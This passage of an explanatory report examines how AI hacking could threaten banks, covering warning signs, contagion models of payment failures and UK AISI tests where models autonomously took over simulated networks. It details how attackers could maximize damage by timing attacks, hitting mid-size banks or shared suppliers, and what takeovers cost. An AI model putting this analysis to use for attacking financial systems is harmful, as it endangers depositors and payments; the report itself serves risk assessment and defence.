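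2. Attackers exploit new flaws sooner. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the time from a patch to the first known exploit. The average was 63 days in 2018–19 and 5 days in 2023, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, put it at about −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Kutscher did not regard the breaches of 2025 as the direct result of AI, so a further fall in this average would not prove much about AI. A better measure is the number of flaws that attackers exploit within 31 days of publication. The security firm VulnCheck tracks this, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 in Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, suggest a normal level of about 200 per half-year. A rise to 400 would count.

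3. Thefts need fewer skilled people. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access. Kutscher reported that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025, in which attackers lock up a victim's files and demand payment, began with access from an earlier break-in. An AI that could do the whole job would make such partnerships less necessary. The measure is the number and experience of the people behind each theft, and the sources are court records and investigators' reports. Five cases in a year would count if, in each, one or two people with no hacking background used AI to steal a bank's money or the customer data of several banks. Trials take time, so this sign may become visible a year or more late.

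4. Cyber insurance becomes much dearer. Insurers pay for many of the losses and see claims that never reach the news. The insurance broker Marsh publishes a quarterly price index. Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3* reported a 96% jump in US cyber prices in the third quarter of 2021, when commercial insurance as a whole rose 14%. Dyson (2026), of S&P Global, attributed the increases of that period to ransomware claims. A rise of 25% for two quarters running would count, provided that other insurance does not rise as fast. Prices can stay low even when danger is growing, because insurers compete for customers. Calm weather also matters: Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, quoted a Marsh executive who said a mild US hurricane season had helped keep competition high across much of the market.

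5. One campaign hits several institutions. The measure is the number of banks that the same attackers enter within a month, from supervisors' and investigators' reports. A shared supplier can produce a high number without any advance in AI. The IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), a study by the International Monetary Fund, describes a ransomware attack on one cloud supplier in late 2023 that caused outages at 60 US credit unions. A more telling threshold is ten banks that the attackers enter by separate routes, with evidence that AI found the routes. That would address the doubtful step in the argument about shared software, which is getting from each bank's website to its ledger.

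6. Well-paid borrowers fall behind on their mortgages. This sign tests the argument about job losses. The measure is the share of home loans to people with excellent credit that are at least 90 days late, from central banks and credit agencies. It would count if the share doubled within a year in areas with many office workers but stayed roughly level elsewhere. An ordinary recession or a rise in interest rates would probably affect both.

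7. Deposits leave banks after an attack. The measure is the change in deposits at attacked banks compared with similar banks, using the banks' regular reports to regulators. Some movement is normal. The IMF found that smaller US banks lost about 5% of their deposits over roughly six quarters after an attack, and Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas (2026), in *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, found slower deposit growth at small banks after attacks but not at large ones. In *Ruffle Feathers* (2026), a study of US branches from 2010 to 2023, deposits at competing banks in the same county rose, so customers still trusted banks in general. A large bank losing 10% of its deposits within a week would count, and so would an outflow from banks that nobody had attacked. Ten per cent is the size of a run on a Bulgarian bank in 2014, which began with false emails and rumours.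 If 25% of household deposits left, about 60% of the large banks in the IMF's sample would fall below the required stock of assets they can sell quickly. Fascione, Scheubel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the App*, offer a way to refine the threshold by estimating "deposits-at-risk", which concerns the outflows of a bank's worst periods instead of its average ones.

8. Payments stop for days. The measure is the time for which customers cannot pay, from the reports of banks, payment networks and central banks. Size matters as well as length. An attack in December 2023 froze the national payment system of Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, according to FStech's *Large cyber attack could cause 'cyber run' or market sell-offs, warns IMF*, without setting off a wider crisis. Three days without service at one of a large country's five biggest banks, or at its main payment network, would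 count. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, estimated that trouble at any one of the five most active US banks would affect 38% of the payment network on average.

9. Intruders alter account records. The measures are the number of accounts with false entries and the time a bank takes to establish the correct balances. Supervisors, auditors and courts would be the sources. One confirmed case would count if it involved the ledgers of two or more banks, or one bank's ledger and its backups, and if the banks needed more than a day to restore the right figures. A bank with a clean copy can recover from a corrupted ledger, so damage to the backups matters a great deal.

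For each of these signs, it matters whether AI was involved. Aldasoro and colleagues note that breach data tend to show the type of incident but give less information about the attackers' tools. A three-day outage that began with a stolen password and an unlocked backup would show that banks are fragile but would be weak evidence for a forecast about AI.

The first few signs could appear years ahead, but they are weak evidence because they are likely even if banks cope well. Altered records at several banks would be strong evidence, but by then there might be little time left to prepare.

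### What it means if the signs are missing

Suppose a deadline passes and none of the nine signs has reached its threshold. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) argued that, contrary to the familiar motto, absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence when someone has looked for the evidence and it would be likelier if the hypothesis were true. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited.

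According to Stephens, clean snow is evidence that no bear came by only if someone checked it for tracks and nobody staying there would have covered them up. The evidence also applies only to a particular period, such as the past week. A quiet 2026 therefore counts against a forecast of disaster in 2026, but hardly at all against one that puts the first trouble in 2030.

Critics of the argument from silence can point out that attacks on banks may go unreported or unnoticed. The IMF noted that firms may be reluctant to share information about attacks because it could damage their reputations, and that incident reports are incomplete and late. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Kutscher described some intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days. If a victim deletes its computer logs after the usual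 90 days, it may never learn how such an intruder got in.

Delayed disclosure also makes public counts lag behind what researchers know, because people who find a flaw commonly keep the details private until a patch is ready. Garrity found that only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic reported had become published CVEs by mid-2026. Critics could take the low count as a sign of how much remains hidden, but Garrity took it as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger, partly because more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own deadline for disclosure.

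If developers give their most capable models only to selected partners, a year without major attacks may also mean that criminals lacked access to the models, not that the models were harmless. Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by. Banco de España noted that AI developers' average score on an academic transparency index had fallen by 17 points, to 41%.

The early signs might not appear before the late ones. If emptying an account takes ten steps, an AI that can complete only nine steals nothing. Aldasoro and colleagues place the turning point where a model can reliably link the steps and adapt them to its target with little human help. A small improvement in ability could then cause a sudden jump in harm, and several signs could appear in the same month.

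Defenders of the argument can accept these objections and still use the test, because the objections only change the numbers. In the illustrative example, a missing sign lowered the probability of the forecast from 20% to 8%. If secrecy and sudden jumps raise the chance that the sign is missing even though the forecast is true from 0.3 to 0.6, its absence lowers the probability only to 14%. At 0.9, the sign is equally likely to be missing whether the forecast is true or false, so the probability stays at 20%. But then the sign's appearance would not support the forecast either, so a forecaster who dismissed its absence could not later cite its appearance as evidence.

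An essay on Read the Sequences describes a case in which missing evidence was treated as confirmation. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". If sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one. In the example with 100 futures, the demanding sign appears in 22, where the probability becomes 64%, and is missing in 78, where it becomes 8%. The weighted average is the original 20%, so the probability cannot rise in both cases. A forecast that no observation could count against gives a bank no reason to expect one thing over another.

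The objections also apply to some signs much more than others. A spy can sit in a bank's network for months, but millions of customers would notice three days without payments. A lack of reported outages is therefore much better evidence than a lack of reported zero-days. Delays in disclosure end eventually, and an annex to the IMF study shows that the typical delay in reporting attacks had been falling. Restricted access is a reason to start counting only when attackers can get comparable models. The objection that abilities could jump suddenly is harder to answer. Tests of the models are the best place to look for such jumps, because they can reveal a new ability before any criminal has used it.

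### Harm done by AI short of AGI

Any harm that appears before AGI arrives will support the weak claim more than the strong one, as the example of faster exploitation shows. Say the weak claim is true in 50 of the 80 illustrative futures where the strong claim is false, and neither is true in the other 30. If the sign appears in 90% of the 50 and 10% of the 30, it appears in 45 and 3 futures, the same total of 48 as before. Of the 66 futures with the sign, the weak claim is true in 45 and the strong claim in 18. Seeing the sign raises the probability of the weak claim from 50% to 68%, but that of the strong claim only from 20% to 27%.

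A theft with an existing model is also weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. It may make a larger disaster less likely, because victims learn from it. The IMF found that firms attacked in the previous two years were 1.2 percentage points less likely to suffer another attack, and found some evidence that they appointed more directors with security expertise. But attackers learn too, and a bank that repairs its website may still have a vulnerable ledger.

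If an existing model helped someone alter records at several unrelated banks, that would be direct evidence that AI can cause harm at the fifth level. It would not show that AGI was close, but it would suggest that a banking collapse could happen before AGI arrived.

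## Economic models of a cyberattack spreading between banks

A cyberattack on one bank can leave others short of money even if the attacker never touches their computers. Banks pay each other in reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. A bank can pay out more in a day than it holds in reserves because payments from other banks keep arriving. If a large bank can still receive payments but cannot send them, it accumulates reserves that the other banks were expecting to receive.

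Economists have built several models of how far such a shortage could spread. Most assume that an attack has already succeeded, so they estimate how much damage it would do but not how likely it is.

### An example with four banks

Suppose Northbank starts the day with £60 million in reserves, and Southbank, Eastbank and Westbank start with £40 million each. In the morning, the other three banks each pay Northbank £30 million. In the afternoon, Northbank is due to pay Southbank £90 million, then Southbank is due to pay Eastbank £60 million, and Eastbank is due to pay Westbank £30 million. On a normal day, all the payments go through and every bank ends with what it had at the start.

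Now suppose attackers disable Northbank's payment software at noon. Northbank has £150 million by then, and the others have £10 million each. Southbank owes Eastbank £60 million, so it is £50 million short. If Southbank doesn't pay, Eastbank is £20 million short of what it owes Westbank. The attackers hit only one bank, but £180 million of the day's £270 million in payments fail. The four banks still have £180 million between them, but five-sixths of it is stuck at Northbank.

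A central bank can break this chain. If it lends Southbank £50 million, with government bonds as security, Southbank can pay Eastbank in full, and Eastbank can pay Westbank without a loan of its own. The £50 million loan therefore allows £90 million of payments to go through.

| Reserves (£ million) | Start of day | Noon | End of day, no lending | End of day, £50 million loan to Southbank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
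| Northbank | 60 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Southbank | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Eastbank | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Westbank | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The loan doesn't help the customers who were expecting the £90 million from Northbank. Southbank also ends the day with nothing in reserve. Restoring its usual £40 million would take a loan of £90 million, the amount Northbank failed to send. Once Northbank recovers, it makes the payment and Southbank can repay the central bank. Recovery could take much longer if the intruders have corrupted Northbank's records, because nobody can then be sure whom Northbank owes.

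The damage also depends on what the other banks know. If the attack had begun overnight and Southbank had heard about it, it could have held back its morning payment and been only £20 million short. But if nervous banks stop paying everyone, payments fail even between banks that have plenty of money.

### When a large US bank stops paying

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ran this kind of calculation on 2018 payments from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. They called it a "pre-mortem" because it examines a disaster before it happens. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of that.

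For each day, the economists removed all the payments that one of the top five banks had sent, left everyone else's payments as they were, and recalculated each bank's reserves at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell below this threshold:

threshold = average over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a bank's reserves normally vary. For example, a bank with average reserves of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $1 billion would be impaired if its reserves fell below $8 billion.

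On average, an attack on one of the top five banks impaired 6% of all banks. Many of these were large, so together they held 38% of all bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. This is the paper's headline figure for the share of the network affected. In the version published in 2022, Eisenbach and colleagues put that share at 31% on average.

An impaired bank is still far from failure. A bank that usually has $10 billion and is down to $7.9 billion counts as impaired, but it can still make payments. The economists also estimated the losses if the missing payments never arrived. For 95% of impaired banks, the loss was at most 37% of tier-1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. A loss of that size would be severe but would not by itself make those banks insolvent.

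Longer attacks do far more damage. The banks' combined shortfall below their impairment thresholds grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion on the fifth, when 37% of banks have run out of reserves. This calculation assumes that the other banks keep paying as usual and that nobody steps in to help. The Federal Reserve can create the reserves it lends, so the $1 trillion is best understood as the amount it might have to lend in an emergency. In 2018, lending that much would have increased its balance sheet by more than 20%.

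In another version, banks react to the shortage by hoarding. Each bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its payments out exceed its payments in by more than they did at any minute of 2018. This barely changes the number of impaired banks, but the failed payments can be worth more than 2.5 times a day's US economic output. The disruption is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a normal day's Fedwire payments are worth more than 30 times daily output. Most of the payments that banks hold back are transfers between financial firms, not payments by their customers.

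An attacker who knew the network well could do more harm by choosing which day to attack. Attacks on the days of the year when payments are usually heaviest had about 11% more impact than average. Attacks on the target's own busiest days had about 25% more impact than average, and those on the worst possible day had about 63% more. An intruder who had spent months reading a bank's payment records might be able to pick such a day.

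An attacker may not need to break into a top-five bank to impair one. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, stopping a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each would have impaired at least one of the top five. On those days it took 24 small banks on average. Including US branches of foreign banks, which make unusually large payments for their size, raised the number of days to 180. Among banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, stopping one was usually enough, and attacking this group would have worked on every business day of the year. Strong defences at the largest banks are therefore less reassuring than they seem, although the attacker would still have to know which smaller banks to hit and when.

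An attacker could also reach many banks at once through a shared supplier. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential client lists to simulate the failure of a data and systems company that serves several large and medium-sized banks. If none of its clients could send payments, banks holding an average of 60% of all assets would be impaired. That figure seems to include the clients, whereas the 38% leaves out the attacked bank, so comparing the two overstates how much further the shortage spreads.

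The economists also considered the loss of CHIPS, a network that nets large dollar payments between banks. Without netting, banks would have to send the full amounts through Fedwire, and the extra payments would average about three times their reserves.

This study uses real data on payments, reserves and client lists, but it assumes the attack, its length and how other banks behave. Its most important assumption is that the attacked bank cannot send any payments. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) examines a real attack that forced a supplier of banking technology offline for several days. As the model predicts, banks with no direct exposure ran short of money and had to borrow or use up reserves. But backup plans at the supplier and its clients cut the effect on payments by more than half, and the ability to send payments after hours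 helped stop the shortage from spreading further. A model without backup plans therefore probably overstates the damage from a typical attack, though an attacker skilled enough to disable the backups too would cause damage closer to the model's estimate.

### Whether large banks could survive a cyber run

The pre-mortem leaves out depositors. In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) asked what would happen if large customers, such as companies and investment funds, rushed to withdraw their money after an attack. These wholesale depositors need their accounts every day to pay wages and settle trades, so they might leave a sound bank for fear that attackers would lock them out of it next.

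Eisenbach and colleagues noted that an attack that freezes a bank's accounts also stops its depositors from withdrawing, which weakens the run at that bank. The risk of a run is greater at banks that are still open.

Duffie and Younger looked at twelve of the largest US financial institutions in late 2018. For every $100 of wholesale deposits, these institutions had about $78 in assets they could sell or use quickly, including $25 in reserves. Duffie and Younger then tested an average large bank against three runs, each lasting 30 days. In the first, which followed the assumptions behind existing regulation, depositors withdrew about 24% of wholesale deposits. They withdrew 50% in the second and 75% in the third.

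The bank survived the first two cases using its own resources. In the third, it had enough assets in total but could not sell them all fast enough, so it fell moderately short of cash. It could cover the gap by borrowing against its bonds, in the market or from the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger concluded that the largest banks could survive even a fairly extreme cyber run.

Some firms are weaker than the average. Custody banks, which hold securities for investors, had only about $50 in liquid assets for every $100 of wholesale deposits, so they would depend on loans in the most severe run.

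In this study, Duffie and Younger used real balance sheets but guessed how fast the runs would be, and they call that guess "highly conjectural". They expected a cyber run to be faster than an ordinary one, and their paper predates the very fast run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample.

Duffie and Younger were more worried about payments than about the banks' survival. Five banks originated more than 60% of the payments on the network that handles most US wages and bills, so losing one of them could slow the whole economy. Frightened firms might also refuse to send money through banks that were still working. Duffie and Younger suggested a spare bank that would lie dormant until an emergency and then process payments between important financial firms. Its only assets would be reserves at the Federal Reserve. Such a safe bank might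 itself encourage people to move money out of ordinary banks, so they proposed limiting the balances it could hold.

### A model of a compromised AI supplier

Neither study models an attack carried out by AI. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models an attack on a company that supplies AI to many banks for jobs such as screening payments for fraud. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells this kind of software. The model has 60 invented suppliers and 220 invented banks, and it treats the attack as a disease that spreads in three stages.

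In the first stage, suppliers infect each other. A healthy supplier with n infected neighbours becomes infected on a given day with this probability:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^n

One infected neighbour gives a 10% chance of infection, and five give a 41% chance. Each day, an infected supplier has an 18% chance of installing a patch and recovering.

In the second stage, infected suppliers damage the banks that use them. The daily chance that a supplier damages a particular bank is

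h = 6 × (s ÷ A) × (0.5 + d)

where s is the bank's exposure to the supplier, A is the bank's assets, and d is its dependence on AI on a scale from 0 to 1. If the exposure equals 5% of assets and the dependence is 0.46, the average in the model, the chance is about 29%. Each hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to the bank's impairment, which also runs from 0 to 1.

In the third stage, losses spread between banks. Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4, each bank that has lent to it loses the amount it lent × 0.55 × the impairment. For example, if Southbank has lent Northbank £10 billion and Northbank's impairment is 0.5, Southbank loses £2.75 billion. A bank fails when such losses exceed 94% of its capital.

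In the model, an attack that starts at one of the most important suppliers impairs 128 of the 220 banks at its peak, makes about eight fail and costs $1.6 trillion on average. An attack on a mid-ranking supplier costs $194 billion, and one on a minor supplier costs nothing. If suppliers take twice as long to install patches, the average loss from an attack on a top supplier rises to $2.3 trillion.

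These figures depend on very strong assumptions. Leytes treats two suppliers as neighbours if any bank uses both, which gives each supplier about 41 neighbours out of a possible 59. At the start of an outbreak, one infected supplier would therefore infect about 23 others (0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18). But an intruder cannot get from a credit-scoring firm to a chatbot company just because the same bank uses both. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks would spread through shared code and login systems instead.

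The third stage is harder to defend, because a bank whose fraud filter has worked badly for a week can still repay its debts, so its lenders have not lost a quarter of their money. Much of the $1.6 trillion comes from turning a technical fault directly into a loss on loans. The pre-mortem, by contrast, treats a blocked payment mainly as a delay.

Leytes chose distributions that broadly resemble published facts about banks and suppliers, but did not fit the model to any country. He warns against reading its figures as forecasts. An accompanying program for spotting dangerous suppliers was also trained on simulated data, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work on real suppliers.

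The comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the loss figures. In the model, simultaneous attacks on ten minor suppliers impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss, far less than an attack on a single top supplier. The modelled danger comes from many banks relying on the same company. Eisenbach and colleagues also found this with real client lists.

### Many AI agents built on one model

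Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, studied a different kind of shared dependence. They are economists in the Federal Reserve system, writing in a personal capacity, and their subject is what happens when many firms run AI agents built on the same underlying model. They start with one agent and adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

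An agent's blast radius is how much it can affect. Suppose an agent controls £50 million, has a 0.1% chance each month of sending a batch of wrong payments, and would lose 20% of the money if it did. The expected loss is £10,000 a month, which a bank could easily afford.

Agents that share a model can all fail at once. If 100 banks each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a disastrous fault in a year, then about one bank has a disaster in a typical year, and the other 99 can help absorb it. If all 100 use the same model, each bank still averages one disaster per century, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 have one together. Adding more banks doesn't reduce that chance. Nagaraj and Lee prove general versions of this result, including for agents that copy or persuade one another.

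A deliberate attacker increases the risk. If the gain from attacking a model grows with the number of banks that use it while the cost of the attack stays the same, a popular model becomes a more attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee also find that banks spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others.

Their most striking claim is that monitoring cannot protect the system against irreversible harm, so the harmful action has to be prevented in advance, for example by limiting how many firms depend on one model. This follows almost directly from their assumption that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. The assumption fits some banking operations better than others. A Fedwire payment is final once it has gone through, but a bank can make an agent wait for approval before sending a large one. A bank with a clean backup can also undo changes to its ledger.

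Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and regard fitting the theory to real data as the main unsolved problem. Their mathematics is a good reason to worry about shared models, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the chance of a common disaster is one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Past losses and the missing probability

Records of past attacks are a different kind of evidence, because they give some indication of how often large losses occur. In May 2026, the IMF warned in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* that extreme losses from cyberattacks could leave firms short of funds, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt markets. It published no new estimates with this warning, but its 2024 research put the typical direct loss at about $0.5 million and an extreme one at $2.5 billion or more. The extreme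 figure had more than quadrupled since 2017, according to the IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024).

A less extreme measure is the largest loss that a statistical model of past attacks predicts for most years. *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector*, in Mexico Business News, quoted the IMF's estimate of $141 million for 2021, about half of an average firm's operating income.

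A loss of $2.5 billion would destroy a small bank, while one of the largest could cover it from a year's profits. This loss is permanent, so it can't be compared directly with the $122 billion in the pre-mortem, which is a shortage that ends when the blocked payments arrive. The IMF's figures also describe attacks from before the most capable AI models existed, and as of 2024 the IMF had found no attack that became systemic. A statistical model based on those attacks therefore provides little evidence about one that hits many banks together.

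The IMF argued in May 2026 that AI makes this kind of attack more likely because so many banks share software. It also said that few people had access to the most capable models and that specialised banking software with secret code is harder to attack than open source software, but it expected both protections to weaken quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), which the IMF published a month later, argued that the main danger was the scale of attacks across shared technology, more than any new type of attack.

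If these models are right, AI mostly changes their inputs: how many banks attackers hit at once, how long the banks stay down, and how often an attack succeeds. The effect on payments would be much the same whether a person or an AI had planned the attack. In the pre-mortem, stopping a top-five bank for a day causes a $122 billion shortfall however often such attacks succeed, but the yearly risk is a hundred times greater if they succeed once a decade than if they succeed once in a thousand years.

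*Cybersecurity and financial stability*, a theoretical paper, links the danger of an attack to how much banks invest in security. When several banks share technology and attackers can get into everyone's systems through the worst-defended bank, regulators should concentrate on that bank. If one capable bank can instead find a flaw and warn the rest, it makes more sense to support the strongest. Estimating the probability that an attack succeeds requires evidence about what AI models can do against real defences and how often attackers have got through.

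## Controlled tests of AI hacking ability

In a controlled test, researchers give an AI model a target they own or have built and count how often it breaks in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked hacking ability this way since 2023. Its latest results, from December 1, 2026, show that two OpenAI models can take over a fairly well-protected company network without human help, although nobody was guarding it during the test.

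### A network with no planted way in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI planted no weak route for the models to find, and it added stronger security controls. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI built the network over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.

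| Model | Released in 2026 | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. People had spent five months building the network, and some news coverage contrasted that with the five-hour run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares building a test with passing one. The true success rate is also somewhat uncertain, even though all twelve runs succeeded, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

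According to AISI, both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulations before.

A setup mistake made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models access to more of the internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder who had already gained some access to the network would. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

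Moving through a network is also the doubtful step in the argument about flaws in shared software, where an intruder needs a separate path to the ledger at each of forty banks. The Astra models found their own paths through a network they had never seen, which suggests that this step may not require AGI. Forty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $6,720. The tests don't show whether the same models could do this inside guarded banks.

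### Single tasks and long simulations

AISI uses two main designs. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which researchers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a flaw they planted. The model has to find and exploit the flaw to read the text. Each task is easy to score and tests one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a finished program does.

In spring 2026, AISI's suite had 95 such tasks in four tiers. The easiest tier suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The next two tiers correspond to about one to three and three to ten years of security experience, and the expert tier to more than ten. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a year later, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them, Claude Mythos Preview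 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. AISI had first put Mythos at 73%. The difference between the top two models is too small to rank them, especially as the expert tier contains few tasks.

The other design is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

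AISI repeated the test in May. A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The new Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved it. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so luck may explain part of the improvement.

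AISI also estimates the longest task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

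Developers may find it hard to avoid this progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in AI's ability to program and work independently.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

An attack with many steps can fail at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 32 is p^32:

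0.90^32 ≈ 3%

0.98^32 ≈ 52%

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time therefore almost never finishes, while one that does so 98% of the time finishes about half the time. By the same formula, Mythos's 3 successes in 10 correspond to 96.3% reliability per step and the newer version's 6 in 10 to 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the success rate.

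*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 85% of the time on short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws and 94% of the time on short simulated network attacks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. But on long operations that required planning and recovery from mistakes, the average success rate more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. This supports the worry that a modest improvement in ability could cause a sudden jump in harm. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding in the July release to succeeding almost every time in the September release.

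Real steps are not equally hard, and a model can often retry a failed step. Recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. If each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, a model that cannot retry has about a 3% chance of completing all 32 steps. With one retry per step, it has a 99% chance of completing each step and about a 72% chance of completing all 32.

### The cost of an attack

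Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a 100-million-token attack with Mythos would cost $5,000 to $10,000, or $50 to $100 per million tokens. The range is wide because developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. With the cheapest models, the price is 50 cents to $1 per million tokens.

AISI's own costs are much lower. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Aldasoro and colleagues put the cost of a slightly newer Opus model at $1,000 to $2,000, about a fifth of the cost of Mythos but more than ten times AISI's figure for Opus.

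The likely explanation is that most of an AI agent's tokens come from rereading the same text. Before each action, the model rereads the record of everything it has done so far. If that record averages 100,000 tokens and the attack takes 1,000 actions, the model processes 100 million tokens but writes only a small part of them. Developers often charge much less for text that a model has recently read.

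Suppose a million tokens cost 50 cents if the model has read them before, $5 if they are new to it and $25 if it writes them. A run of 100 million tokens then costs $83.50 if 97 million are repeated, 2 million are new and 1 million are written, but $1,500 if half are new and half are written. The higher estimates therefore probably overstate the cost of a typical attack.

An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts, so the average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. Mythos took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, at $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt, so each takeover would cost about $17,000 to $33,000. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a harder network every time, for a median of $168. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs far less, at $1.19, but on The Last Ones that model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when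 Anthropic released it in 2025.

Mythos's performance on The Last Ones was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with more tokens. A criminal group or state willing to pay for longer runs might do better than the test results suggest. At these prices, access to the best models is likely to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than money.

### Whether other models can match Mythos

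Anthropic published its own assessment of Mythos's hacking ability when it announced the model. Aldasoro and colleagues, who cite that assessment, credit Mythos with carrying out multi-step attacks that combine several flaws. Restricting the model to selected partners protects banks for long only if other developers' models cannot carry out such attacks.

GPT-5.5 reached a similar level on AISI's tests within weeks. Smaller and cheaper models have taken longer. AISI looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best one it had tested by July was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On single tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and typically stalled after step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on single tasks and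 further behind on The Last Ones.

In these comparisons, the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI cautioned that the narrowing does not predict how quickly open-weight models will catch up with the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Because the comparisons use AISI's own tasks, they also don't show whether a small model could find the flaws that Mythos found in real software. AISI and its US counterpart tested a newer model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading American models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

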